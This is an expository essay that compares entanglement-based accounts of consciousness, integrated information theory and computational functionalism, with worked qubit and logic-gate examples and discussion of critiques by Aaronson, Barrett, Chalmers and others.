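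In the brain, this produces a cycle. Particles begin as separate elementary minds and become entangled in larger and larger clusters until one reaches the threshold. A single conscious self then chooses one of the available outcomes, and this choice is the collapse. Some of the separated parts leave as signals to the muscles, new sensory signals replace them, and the cycle starts again.

Georgiev contrasts this with the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, in which the collapse itself creates a flash of experience. He objects that an experience created by a collapse comes too late to choose the collapse's outcome. But his own account makes the self short-lived. After each choice there are only elementary minds, until most of the same parts combine again. Georgiev calls the next large cluster a future version of the same self, but his rule for counting minds does not explain why it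 should be the same one.

### Arkhipov's graded version

The neuroscientist Anton Arkhipov keeps the idea of a whole that does not factor but allows it to be classical. Arkhipov (2022), in *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness*, describes a system by a function of its variables, which might be positions, spins or the voltages of neurons. If

f(x₁, x₂, …) = f₁(x₁) × f_rest(x₂, …)

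then x₁ is separable from the rest. He gives an example with ten variables whose function factors into one function of five variables, one function of two and three functions of a single variable. On his hypothesis, the group of five and the group of two are conscious to a very small degree, and the single variables are not conscious at all. The amount of consciousness depends on how many variables a group contains and how strongly non-separable they are. It can be arbitrarily small.

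By Arkhipov's criterion, a system whose parts interact strongly can still have no consciousness. Suppose the force between two particles depends only on the difference between their positions, r₁ − r₂. The function does not factor in terms of r₁ and r₂, but it does factor in terms of the particles' centre of mass, (r₁ + r₂)/2, and their separation, r₁ − r₂, because the force affects only the separation. The system therefore has no consciousness, however strong the force is. Arkhipov thinks that water, copper and even superconductors are nearly separable for similar reasons when described in terms of suitable collective motions.

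Arkhipov expects the brain to be an exception. He suggests that its non-separable variables are large-scale ones, such as the voltages of neurons or the activity of groups of neurons, rather than Porter's entangled electrons. He acknowledges that nobody knows how separable the brain is.

The extension to classical systems has a drawback. At any moment, a classical system has an exact value for every variable, so its actual state has no entanglement-like unity. Arkhipov instead applies his test to the *Liouville density*, which gives the probabilities of the states that the system might occupy. If someone glues two coins side by side, both heads up, and shakes them in a closed box, the probabilities are one half for two heads and one half for two tails. These probabilities do not factor into separate probabilities for each coin, even though the coins have landed in one definite way.

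Arkhipov admits that it is unintuitive to make consciousness depend on an ensemble of possible states. He also needs a physical rule for choosing the ensemble, because if the probabilities only represented ignorance, opening the box could change what the coins experience. One of his suggestions is to record how often different firing rates occur over a period such as 100 milliseconds. But whether neurons look separable may depend on the period. They do over microseconds, because they have no time to influence one another, but they may not over 100 milliseconds.

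Arkhipov's claim that *feedforward* systems, in which influence never returns to an earlier component, have no consciousness has a related problem. He argues that the inputs determine every later variable, so one can replace the later variables with functions of the inputs. But a wire that copies a random bit gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, like the coins, and these probabilities don't factor. The proof works only if the copied bit doesn't count as a variable, and Arkhipov would have to explain why it doesn't.

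### The three versions compared

| | Porter | Georgiev | Arkhipov |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one system | One of the tensor factors that exist at that moment | A pure state that does not factor | A group of variables whose joint function does not factor |
| Whether tiny systems have experience | No, because they lack the necessary structure | Yes, even a single particle with its own pure state | A single variable has none, and a small non-separable group has a minute amount |
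| Whether the account needs collapse | Yes, in the form of jumps between sets of factors | Yes, at an energy threshold | No |

### Merging and splitting three qubits

Three qubits are enough to show how the versions differ. Start with an entangled pair and a separate third qubit:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 × |0⟩ = (|000⟩ + |110⟩)/√2.

Now apply a *controlled-NOT* gate from the second qubit to the third, which flips the third qubit if the second is 1. The first term stays the same and the second becomes |111⟩, giving

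(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2.

No qubit has a pure state of its own any more, so none of them factors out and all three form one whole. Finally, measuring whether the third qubit is 0 or 1 gives each result with probability one half. A result of 0 leaves the three qubits in the state |000⟩, and a result of 1 leaves them in |111⟩. Both are products of three single-qubit states, even though only the third qubit was measured.

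For Georgiev, there are two minds at the start, one after the gate and three after the measurement, all of them elementary. Three qubits alone are presumably far below his energy threshold, so the measuring device has to supply the rest. The number of minds at the end also depends on what one measures. If the experimenter applies a Hadamard gate to the third qubit before measuring it, the first two stay entangled, leaving two minds instead of three.

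Porter would find no minds at any step, because all the factors are too small. If these states are the real ones, the monads have sizes of four and two at the start, eight after the gate, and two, two and two at the end. But his account also allows the world to jump from (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 to |000⟩ before any measurement, and he has not given the rule that determines whether it does.

Arkhipov holds that the entangled pair has a minute amount of consciousness and the third qubit has none. He suggests measuring non-separability with something like *entanglement entropy*, which for a pure state is the uncertainty in the reduced state of one part. This is one bit for the original pair, and it is still one bit after the gate, however the three qubits are divided into two groups. Any increase in consciousness would therefore come from the whole having three variables instead of two. Arkhipov does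 not yet have a formula for combining non-separability with the number of variables.

If only one outcome is real, the amount is zero after the measurement. Without collapse, the measuring device becomes entangled with the qubits, so the non-separable system grows instead of splitting. Arkhipov's hypothesis doesn't require collapse, but its implications at this step depend on whether collapse happens.

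Arkhipov and Georgiev also differ if the entangled pair is instead in the state √0.99|00⟩ + √0.01|11⟩, which is close to the product |00⟩. Its entanglement entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so Arkhipov can treat it as much less conscious than the original pair. For Georgiev it is still one mind, because the state does not factor. Georgiev would count one mind even if the second term were a million times less probable, but two if it vanished.

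Porter hoped to find this sharp boundary, but systems can easily cross it by accident, because interactions usually leave them at least slightly entangled. If two people's minds were large tensor factors, a single gate acting on one qubit from each could merge them. In a later comment, Porter acknowledged that entanglement may provide "too much unity", since a theory has to tie the parts of one self together while keeping different selves apart. He thinks a quantum theory can do this, but only with somewhat unusual dynamics or an unusual account of what exists.

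Porter's and Georgiev's versions therefore both require collapse. Arkhipov can say that weak connections contribute very little consciousness, but his boundary is then less useful. If a brain is very slightly non-separable from the air around it, his definition strictly includes the air, and any cut-off that excludes the air would need its own justification. All three versions also depend on how one divides the world into parts.

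### Does experience require quantum physics?

Several of Porter's readers asked why a sufficiently complicated classical system could not also be a mind. One pointed out that classical computers can simulate quantum systems, though more slowly, but Porter already accepts that an unconscious machine could imitate a conscious mind.

Porter replies that classical theories cannot identify experiences with anything physical. Many microstates share the same firing rates, and he argues that a relation between many physical states and one experience cannot be an identity. A classical theory therefore needs an additional law connecting physical states to experiences, which makes it a form of dualism. If an experience is the state of a single tensor factor, it can be identical with one exact physical state.

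This reply is not decisive. Someone who identifies pain with a pattern of firing rates identifies it with the pattern itself, not with each exact state that realises it. Many exact states can realise the pattern, but on this view there is still one pattern and one experience. To rule out this identity, Porter has to fall back on his claim that experiences are exact and patterns are not.

Entanglement also leaves much of the original puzzle unsolved. Porter complains that nothing in a pattern of neural firing is blue, but a list of amplitudes isn't blue either. A reader accused him of making the same leap as his opponents by declaring that the degrees of freedom of an entangled system simply are someone's thoughts. He admitted that he had spoken ambiguously about the relation between the thing itself and its mathematical description. He maintains that his opponents cannot explain how the identities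 they propose could be true, but at this stage he cannot explain how his own could be true either.

Another reader argued that people would describe their experience the same way whether or not their brains contained large entangled systems, so what they say can't be evidence of entanglement. Porter answered that the entangled self is where the chain of causes from the senses ends and the chain leading to movement begins, so it would affect what people say. This answer makes the theory easier to refute, because it requires large entangled states to survive in a warm, wet brain and do something useful there.

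In his later comment, Porter wrote that evidence that quantum biology plays a role in conscious thought was still lacking. He considered microtubules the best candidate, but expected decisive evidence to be hard to get, given how long researchers had argued about quantum effects in photosynthesis. He no longer treated entanglement as the only possible source of physical wholes. He had first thought that knots in electromagnetic or gravitational fields might be the basis of consciousness, and he now counted such topological structures among the candidates, along with quantum states and many other structures.

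## The view that a mind is a maximum of integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) also identifies minds with physical wholes, but it defines those wholes by how a system's parts affect one another rather than by a shared quantum state. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version.

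Proponents of integrated information theory start from properties that they think every experience must have, and look for a physical counterpart to each. For example, nobody experiences the left half of a visual scene separately from the right half, so the theory requires a conscious system to have causal powers that its separate parts lack. An experience also has a definite extent, which includes the scene in front of a person but not the wall behind her head, so the theory requires a conscious system to have a definite set of physical parts. These steps are inferences rather than proofs, but they lead to a procedure that one could in principle apply to any system.

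### From units to a number

The procedure needs a list of *units*, such as neurons or logic gates, and their *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state from every present state. These probabilities must describe what would happen if someone set the units to a given state, because units can be correlated without influencing each other. IIT 4.0 assumes that the units have finitely many states, that they change in discrete steps, and that their next states are independent of one another given the present state.

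Next, take any set of units as a candidate. Its current state makes some next states more likely than chance, and the procedure picks out the one on which the current state has the greatest effect. It then cuts the candidate into parts by replacing some of the influences between them with random noise. A cut has a direction, so it can remove A's influence on B and leave B's influence on A. The loss from a cut is

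φₑ(θ) = p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p^θ(s′|s)].

Here θ is the cut, s is the current state, and s′ is the next state that the procedure picked out. The intact system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s), and the cut system with probability p^θ(s′|s). The logarithm is the number of times the cut halves the probability. Multiplying by p(s′|s) lowers the score of a system that spreads its influence over many possible next states.

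A similar formula gives the loss for the system's most strongly specified past state, and the smaller of the two losses is the loss for that cut. Most systems lose less from some cuts than from others, so the theory measures integration at the cut that makes the least difference. To compare cuts fairly, it divides each loss by the number of possible connections the cut severs and selects the cut with the lowest ratio. The undivided loss at that cut is the *system integrated information*, written φₛ.

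In IIT 4.0, φₛ determines which systems are conscious, and capital Φ measures how much consciousness they have. Calculating Φ means working out what each subset of a conscious system's units specifies about the system's past and future, then adding up the contributions of these subsets and of the overlaps between them. Earlier versions also used Φ to identify the conscious systems, and much of the criticism is about those versions.

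### Two units with and without feedback

Suppose units A and B can each be on or off, and each takes the state the other had one step earlier. If both are on now, both will be on at the next step with probability 1. Cutting B's influence on A reduces the probability that A will be on to ½, so the loss is log₂ 2 = 1 for one severed connection. Cutting both influences reduces the probability that both will be on to ¼, so the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 for two severed connections.

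The two ratios are equal. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by taking the cut with the larger loss, which makes φₛ = 2. The calculation for the past gives the same result. Each unit alone scores zero, because its next state doesn't depend on its present one. The pair is therefore conscious, unless a larger system containing it scores higher.

Without the feedback, B still copies A, but A turns on or off at random. The current state still makes a difference, because it guarantees that B will be on next. But A no longer depends on B, so cutting B's influence on A changes nothing. The two probabilities in the formula are therefore equal, the logarithm is zero, and φₛ = 0.

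The same reasoning applies to any system, however complicated, in which some units cannot influence others, even indirectly. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a unit must both affect the rest of a system and be affected by it to be part of that system from the inside. Arkhipov also denies that one-way systems are conscious, but the result follows more directly in IIT because its cuts have a direction.

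Tononi's group has since changed its conclusion about the two units with feedback. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) consider a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can switch the unit on and off and see that its current state determines its next one. But left to itself, the unit can only stay as it is, so they conclude that it makes no difference to itself. They therefore cap φₛ at −log₂ p(s′|s), which is zero when the current state s makes the next state s′ certain, and they apply the same limit to the past.

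Suppose each unit in the pair copies the other's state with probability q and otherwise takes the opposite state. IIT 4.0 then gives φₛ = 2q² log₂(2q), which the revision caps at −2 log₂ q.

| Probability of a correct copy | φₛ in IIT 4.0 | φₛ after the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The change lowers the perfectly reliable pair from the highest score to zero. Mayner and colleagues made it for conceptual reasons, not because of an experiment. The score therefore depends heavily on how the theory translates the properties of experience into mathematics, and there may be other reasonable translations.

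### A boundary without a size threshold

A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping candidates, including each hemisphere and the whole brain minus one neuron, and many of them may have a positive φₛ. Under the rule of *exclusion*, only the overlapping candidate with the highest φₛ is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues call that candidate a *complex*. In one of their examples, a set of three units scores 0.13, a pair within that set scores 0.17, and one unit of the pair scores 0.06 by itself, so the pair is the complex. The procedure then searches the remaining units for further complexes.

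The theory sets no minimum size. The third unit is excluded because the set that includes it is easier to cut, but a much bigger set would score highest if it were sufficiently well integrated. The theory also selects the units, states and time steps that give the highest score out of all possible choices. This directly answers Porter's complaint that physics gives no reason to prefer one coarse-graining of a brain over another.

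This view gives a conscious system an exact boundary, but a smooth change in the physics can move that boundary abruptly and split one subject into several. Mayner and colleagues describe six units whose behaviour becomes more predictable as a parameter K increases. When K is above about 0.775, all six form one complex. Below that value, they split into complexes of two units each.

Exclusion also makes a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings. A group of neurons could lose its experience because a larger group around it became more integrated, even if nothing inside the smaller group changed. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that this conflicts with the theory's claim that experience exists for itself. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, reply that existing for itself means not depending on an observer's point of view, which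 is compatible with depending on surrounding matter. Their reply removes the contradiction, but it is still odd that a change elsewhere could end someone's experience.

The theory did not always include the exclusion rule. In a 2008 version, *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, complexes could overlap, and a highly integrated one could lie inside a less integrated one. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, list exclusion among the theory's basic principles. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but they think it is the only one of the theory's axioms that isn't obvious from introspection.

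Even if exclusion is correct, it separates subjects from one another without separating matter that has experience from matter that doesn't. Barrett and colleagues conclude that, under IIT, complexes fill all of space. Most have almost no content, and Tononi's group calls these "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for structures above some level of complexity. That would be closer to ordinary usage but would bring back the kind of threshold that exclusion was meant to avoid.

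### Matrices, expanders and rings

Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, accepts that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness, but argues that it cannot be sufficient. He used an older definition of Φ, which splits a system's *n* variables into two groups and adds up how much each group's inputs affect the other's outputs. The weakest split is the one where this total, divided by the size of the smaller group, is lowest. Φ is the undivided total for that split.

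His example is a machine that multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed matrix. It treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at *n* points, a technique that also helps protect CDs and DVDs against errors. Each number can take *p* values, where *p* is a large prime. Every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as much as possible, so the machine is extremely integrated.

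It is so well integrated that all divisions tie for weakest. The amounts they give for Φ range from 2 log₂ *p* to *n* log₂ *p*, and the older definition had no rule for choosing among them. Aaronson broke the tie by keeping half of the matrix's rows and using each one twice, which gives

Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*.

This is half the information the machine can hold. With *n* = 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He got this high value by making the machine *less* integrated, which he took as a sign that the definition was fragile.

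A real machine would do the multiplication with logic gates, each connected to only a few others, so the Φ of the gates might be much lower. Aaronson replied with *expander graphs*, networks in which each gate has few connections but any group of gates that isn't already very large connects to a noticeably larger group. Each gate needs only three wires and can be as simple as an XOR gate, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on. He was confident that such a network could have a very large Φ, but he didn't prove it. When a reader pointed out that large expanders are hard to build because the wires run out of space, he answered that the brain faces the same problem.

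There is now a proof for a similar system under IIT 4.0. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of N units. At each step a unit comes on if an odd number of three units are on, namely itself and its next two neighbours. If N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring has a φₛ of at least 4 and every smaller set of its units scores below 4, so the ring is a complex and exclusion does not rule it out. When all the units are on,

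Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N)/(2N) − 1,

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down. This is more than 26 million for 20 units and about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40.

Φ grows this fast because every stretch of at least three neighbouring units adds to it, and so does every collection of stretches that share a unit. At least N²/8 stretches run through any given unit, and each additional stretch doubles the number of collections. Mayeux verified every step of the proof with the computer program Lean. The result confirms that a very simple device can have an enormous Φ under the current theory. It doesn't show that the ring is more conscious than a person, since nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, and the known upper limits on Φ grow even faster.

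The 2025 revision appears to remove both examples, because Aaronson's machine and Mayeux's ring are deterministic, so their φₛ is zero. This is a weak defence because physical gates occasionally make errors, and even a small amount of randomness raises the upper bound on φₛ above zero. Mayeux's proof doesn't cover noisy gates, so it is unknown whether a noisy ring would still outscore all of its parts. But it would be surprising if never making errors were what kept an array of XOR gates from being conscious.

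### Accepting the conscious grid

Tononi does not treat all such results as refutations. According to Barrett and colleagues, a flat grid of logic gates connected to their nearest neighbours has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive. Tononi and Andrew Haun have argued that the experience of space comes from grid-like networks. Connected patches of the grid overlap in the same pattern as regions of the visual field, so Tononi and Haun think an inactive grid would experience an empty expanse.

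Aaronson raised a rough version of his objection with Tononi at a conference. As he remembers it, Tononi answered that one should begin with experience rather than approach the theory like a mathematician. Aaronson thinks a theory can begin anywhere, but that we must still check it against counterexamples once it is complete. One of his readers objected that common sense has often been wrong in science, as quantum mechanics shows. Aaronson replied that quantum mechanics still had to match classical physics for ordinary objects. If a theory is wrong in the cases where we are most confident, we have little reason to trust it about a foetus or a computer.

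In a different defence, Barrett and colleagues point out that an inactive grid never changes, so it would have one extremely simple experience when first assembled and no others while it stays inactive. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary and how complex they are. Of these quantities, the grid would score high only on average Φ.

This makes the grid less troubling, and the same reply works for Mayeux's ring when all its units are on, because that state never changes either. It works less well for the matrix machine, whose state can keep changing if its output is fed back in as its next input, as Aaronson suggested. Accepting this defence also means giving up the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness.

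### Does every physical system have a value?

The objections so far assume that integrated information can be calculated for the system in question. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that this is impossible for most physical systems, even with unlimited computing power. They were writing about the 2014 version, which required a measure of distance between sets of probabilities but gave no compelling reason to choose one measure over another. Albantakis and colleagues have since adopted a measure that they claim is the only one with the properties they require, but two other problems remain.

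One problem concerns continuous quantities. The theory compares a system's behaviour with what would happen if all its states were equally likely. The voltage across a neuron's membrane has no exact upper or lower limit, and no probability distribution makes infinitely many equally spaced values equally likely. Researchers could round the voltage to a finite number of values, but there are many ways to do so, and nobody has shown that the score stays finite as the rounding gets finer.

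The other problem is that the procedure requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, but coarse descriptions often leave out information from the past that matters. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step, where we record only whether it is above some threshold. A number just above the threshold stays above it at the next step with probability ½, while any higher number is certain to. "Above the threshold" therefore has no single transition probability, and we can't calculate an average by treating all numbers above the threshold as equally likely, because there are infinitely many.

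IIT requires a comparison of *all* descriptions, so one undefined case can leave the maximum undefined. A defender who restricted the theory to descriptions without this problem would have to drop that requirement. Barrett and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kleiner and Tull to use whole future histories instead of the next state, and find that it does not supply the missing probabilities. They note that brains have memory under the descriptions scientists typically use, and that nobody has calculated Φ for a realistic model of any physical system. Experiments on people therefore rely on substitute measures, and how closely these approximate Φ is unknown.

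Mayner and colleagues derive the transition probabilities of large units from those of the smallest ones. This helps if the world ultimately consists of a finite number of memoryless units, but current fundamental physics describes continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory for fields, in particular the electromagnetic field, and perhaps basing it on the structure of a single moment. That might solve both problems, but causes and effects would lose their central role, so it would no longer be the same theory.

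Even when all the numbers exist and the theory gives a definite answer about what the units are, a tiny change in noise can reverse that answer. Mayner and colleagues analyse two noisy units that can also be treated as one larger unit, which counts as on only when both are on. The two small units have the higher φₛ if the noise parameter is below 0.096, and the large unit does if it is above that value.

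Exact ties cause a further difficulty. Suppose that three identical units influence one another equally, that each of the three pairs has a φₛ of 0.2, and that all three units together have 0.1. The pairs overlap, so exclusion allows at most one of them to be conscious, but they are tied. In such cases, Albantakis and colleagues pass over the tied candidates and select the next best unique one, which here is the set of three. This is hard to reconcile with their own principle that what exists is what exists the most. Strengthening one connection by an arbitrarily small amount would also move the boundary of the mind from all three units to a pair. Perfect ties may be rare in nature, but a law about which systems are conscious should still cover them without an exception.

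### Integrated information in quantum systems

The standard formula in IIT 4.0 does not fit entangled states. A Hadamard gate on the first qubit, followed by a controlled-NOT gate from the first to the second, turns |00⟩ into the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The formula would multiply the two qubits' separate probabilities and give each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼, even though 01 and 10 never occur. A quantum version therefore has to drop the assumption that, given the current state, the units' next states are independent of each other.

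*Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023), by Larissa Albantakis and colleagues, extends integrated information theory (IIT) to quantum mechanisms. In IIT, a *mechanism* is a subset of a system's units that specifies a cause and an effect within the system. Measuring a mechanism's integration isn't enough to find a conscious system, because one must also compare whole candidate systems and exclude any that overlap with a more integrated one.

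Tegmark had earlier applied the idea to quantum systems using *mutual information*, which measures how much one can learn about one part of a state from the other. It equals the sum of the two parts' uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole. For the entangled pair this is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, because each qubit alone is completely uncertain while the pair is in a definite state. For the two coins glued together and shaken in a box, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two qubits in a product of pure states, it is zero.

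By this measure an entangled pair is more integrated than any pair of coins could be. But ordinary correlation also raises the score, so a positive score does not show the special unity that Porter was looking for. The entangled pair also keeps its 2 bits if the qubits never interact again, whereas IIT's causal measure does not count correlation between parts that no longer influence each other, unless a quantum version does. Entanglement is therefore different from integration in IIT's sense, and the neurons in IIT's models need no entanglement to form a complex.

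The score also depends on how one divides the system into parts. The two gates that produced the entangled pair are reversible, so one can use them to define a different pair of qubits, for which the same state is |00⟩. These two qubits have no mutual information.

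## The view that a mind is a computation

Integrated information depends on how a system's parts are connected, so under integrated information theory (IIT), two machines that do the same job can differ in whether they are conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from IIT 4.0 with three circuits of three units each. All three count eight inputs before giving an output and step through eight overall states in the same order. But one circuit is a single complex with high Φ, while another splits into two smaller complexes with low Φ.

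*Computational functionalism* is the view that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computation, whatever its material. Its supporters disagree about how much detail a computation includes. The three circuits carry out the same computation if only inputs and outputs count, but not if the way each unit depends on the others also counts. Most supporters think the method matters. On their view, sorting a list by swapping neighbours is a different computation from sorting it by merging sorted halves, even though the result is the same.

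None of this specifies which computation a system must perform to be conscious. David Chalmers avoids the question by starting with a human being, whom we know to be conscious, and asking what a copy must preserve to be conscious too.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's *functional organisation* by how many components it has, which states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on inputs and on the current states of all the components. He argues that two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, have the same kind of experience, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to determine how they would behave. He means this as a law of nature, so it can hold even if we can imagine exceptions.

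Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon system with the same organisation as a conscious man has no experience. He calls this system Robot. Suppose also that we replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron would. We then replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and continue until only chips remain. The organisation is the same at every stage, so the man's behaviour never changes, but at the end he is a copy of Robot.

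Along the way, his experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many. Chalmers thinks a sudden loss is very implausible, because swapping one neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If experience fades, there is someone at a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Joe is attentive and reasons well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that the experience never fades and Robot is conscious.

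An opponent could accept a sudden loss. Porter's theory and IIT already allow abrupt changes. For example, IIT's six-unit complex splits into pairs when its units become slightly less predictable. People who hold these theories have already accepted such jumps on other grounds.

An opponent could also accept that Joe is mistaken. Chalmers points out that when experience fades in ordinary life, as in falling asleep, the person also functions differently, so ordinary life provides no test of a case in which experience fades but functioning stays the same. Anyone who already dismisses Robot's reports about its experience also has little reason to trust Joe's, since the same organisation produces both. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, reports a related complaint from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks the argument begs the question because the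 dispute is about whether experience could change while behaviour stayed the same.

The philosopher John Searle imagines a patient who does notice that his sight is fading. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this new thought, since the remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are producing the patient's horror.

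Godfrey-Smith denies that the replacement could happen as described, because chips would differ from neurons in timing, if only by a millisecond, and in many other details. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only needs to stay within the range of a neuron's own variation. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change with use, so small differences compound. If he is right that no chip can do a neuron's job exactly, that would not refute Chalmers's principle, which covers only systems with the same organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could hold even if every conscious system had neurons. But we could then conclude little about computers from it.

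### Switching between two circuits

The fading qualia argument (*qualia* are the felt qualities of experience) does not rule out a silicon copy that sees blue where the original sees red, because Joe would then be right about how vivid his experiences are and how they differ from one another. Chalmers addresses this case with a further argument, called *dancing qualia*.

Suppose we divide the path from neurons to silicon into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. We then build the silicon circuit for that step, install it in the man's head beside the neurons it copies, and add a switch that decides which of the two controls the rest of his brain. Flipping the switch noticeably changes the colour he sees when he looks at the apple in front of him, perhaps from red to blue. But his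 organisation is the same either way, so he doesn't show surprise, remark on the change or believe that anything has happened, however many times we flip the switch.

Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe. He adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone now, since the molecules in a brain are constantly changing while its functions stay the same. He admits that his argument might not rule out a shift between nearly identical shades, or differences that depend on a system's speed or history.

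An opponent of this argument has to deny that an attentive, rational person would notice a large change in experience. This is close to the premise about Joe, so the two arguments are less independent than they look. In both, the person's judgements follow his organisation, and the question is whether his experience must too.

### A rock that runs a program

The replacement argument is useful only if there is a fact about which organisation a system has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a simple kind. If he is right, a rock carries out whatever computation makes a person conscious.

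Putnam seems to count a system as carrying out a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that each physical state causes the next one in the right order. For example, the units A and B from IIT each copy the other's last state, so if A starts on and B off, they swap states at every step. Putnam argues that an object exposed to radiation from its surroundings is never in exactly the same total state twice, so we can label a rock's states during the four minutes from 12:00 to 12:04 as r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄.

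| Minute beginning | State of the rock | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | on | off |
| 12:01 | r₂ | off | on |
| 12:02 | r₃ | on | off |
| 12:03 | r₄ | off | on |

If we count "r₁ or r₃" as A on and B off, and "r₂ or r₄" as A off and B on, the rock goes through the program's four steps in order. A longer program needs only a longer list of matches.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He thinks some pattern of its molecular movements has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, and that a big enough wall would run any program a brain runs. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that physics contains voltages and masses but no symbols, so something is a computer only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

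### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that the matching covers only what happened in those four minutes. A real copying pair would also stay on if both units were on. No state of the rock corresponds to both units being on, so nothing about the rock makes this true. The rock's actual transitions are also unreliable, since a passing cloud could have sent it from r₁ to a state that isn't on the list.

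These requirements are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains something that runs as reliably as a clock, and a "dial", which is a mark that could have been different. We can then match the states the rock would have gone through with a different mark to the steps that begin with both units on. Chalmers proves that any object with such a clock and dial carries out every computation that has no inputs.

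Matching the rock's states to the pair's is harder if the pair has inputs. Suppose the pair has a button that makes both units keep their states for one step, and a tap on the rock counts as pressing it. If someone had tapped the rock during the second minute, the pair should have stayed with A off and B on. But the rock's clock would still have moved on to r₃, which counts as A on and B off. So the matching fails for an input that never occurred, even though it fits everything that happened.

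Even this requirement can be gotten around. If every tap leaves a dent, a tapped rock is in a different state from an untapped one, and we can match the new state to whatever state the program requires. In general, any system that has a dial and records its inputs carries out every computation that would give the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always prints 0. If it has a dial and records its inputs, it counts as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

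He solves this by requiring each component to have its own physical part, so A must be one region of the rock and B another. The rule must also hold for every combination of their states. Suppose the left half is A and the right half is B, and each goes through four states. If the left half is in its first state and the right half is in its second, both count as on, and the rule requires them to stay on. But if the halves don't affect each other, each moves to its next state, which counts as off, so the rule fails.

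A system could still qualify without really performing the computation if every part recorded the states of all the parts at every step. With three components, the records would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. A brain has far more than three components, so a system that imitated one this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated thought. This is a convincing answer to Putnam because it excludes the rock without declaring some groupings of its states unnatural.

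### What the answer leaves open

Chalmers thinks the impossibly large fakes should not count either. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but does not define the term. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a component may not stay in one place.

Searle's complaint about interpretation also needs an answer. Campero and colleagues describe a gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts means 1, it is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts means 1, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Chalmers defines organisation without labelling the states, so both names describe the same pattern of causes, and the choice of label seems harmless for his purposes.

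One object might also carry out several different complex computations at once, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Shagrir argues that the available accounts of implementation allow it, so one system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds. The result is stranger if both computations use the same parts, because a person's brain might then have a second mind that the person knows nothing about. Computational functionalism has no equivalent of IIT's exclusion rule, which covers such overlaps.

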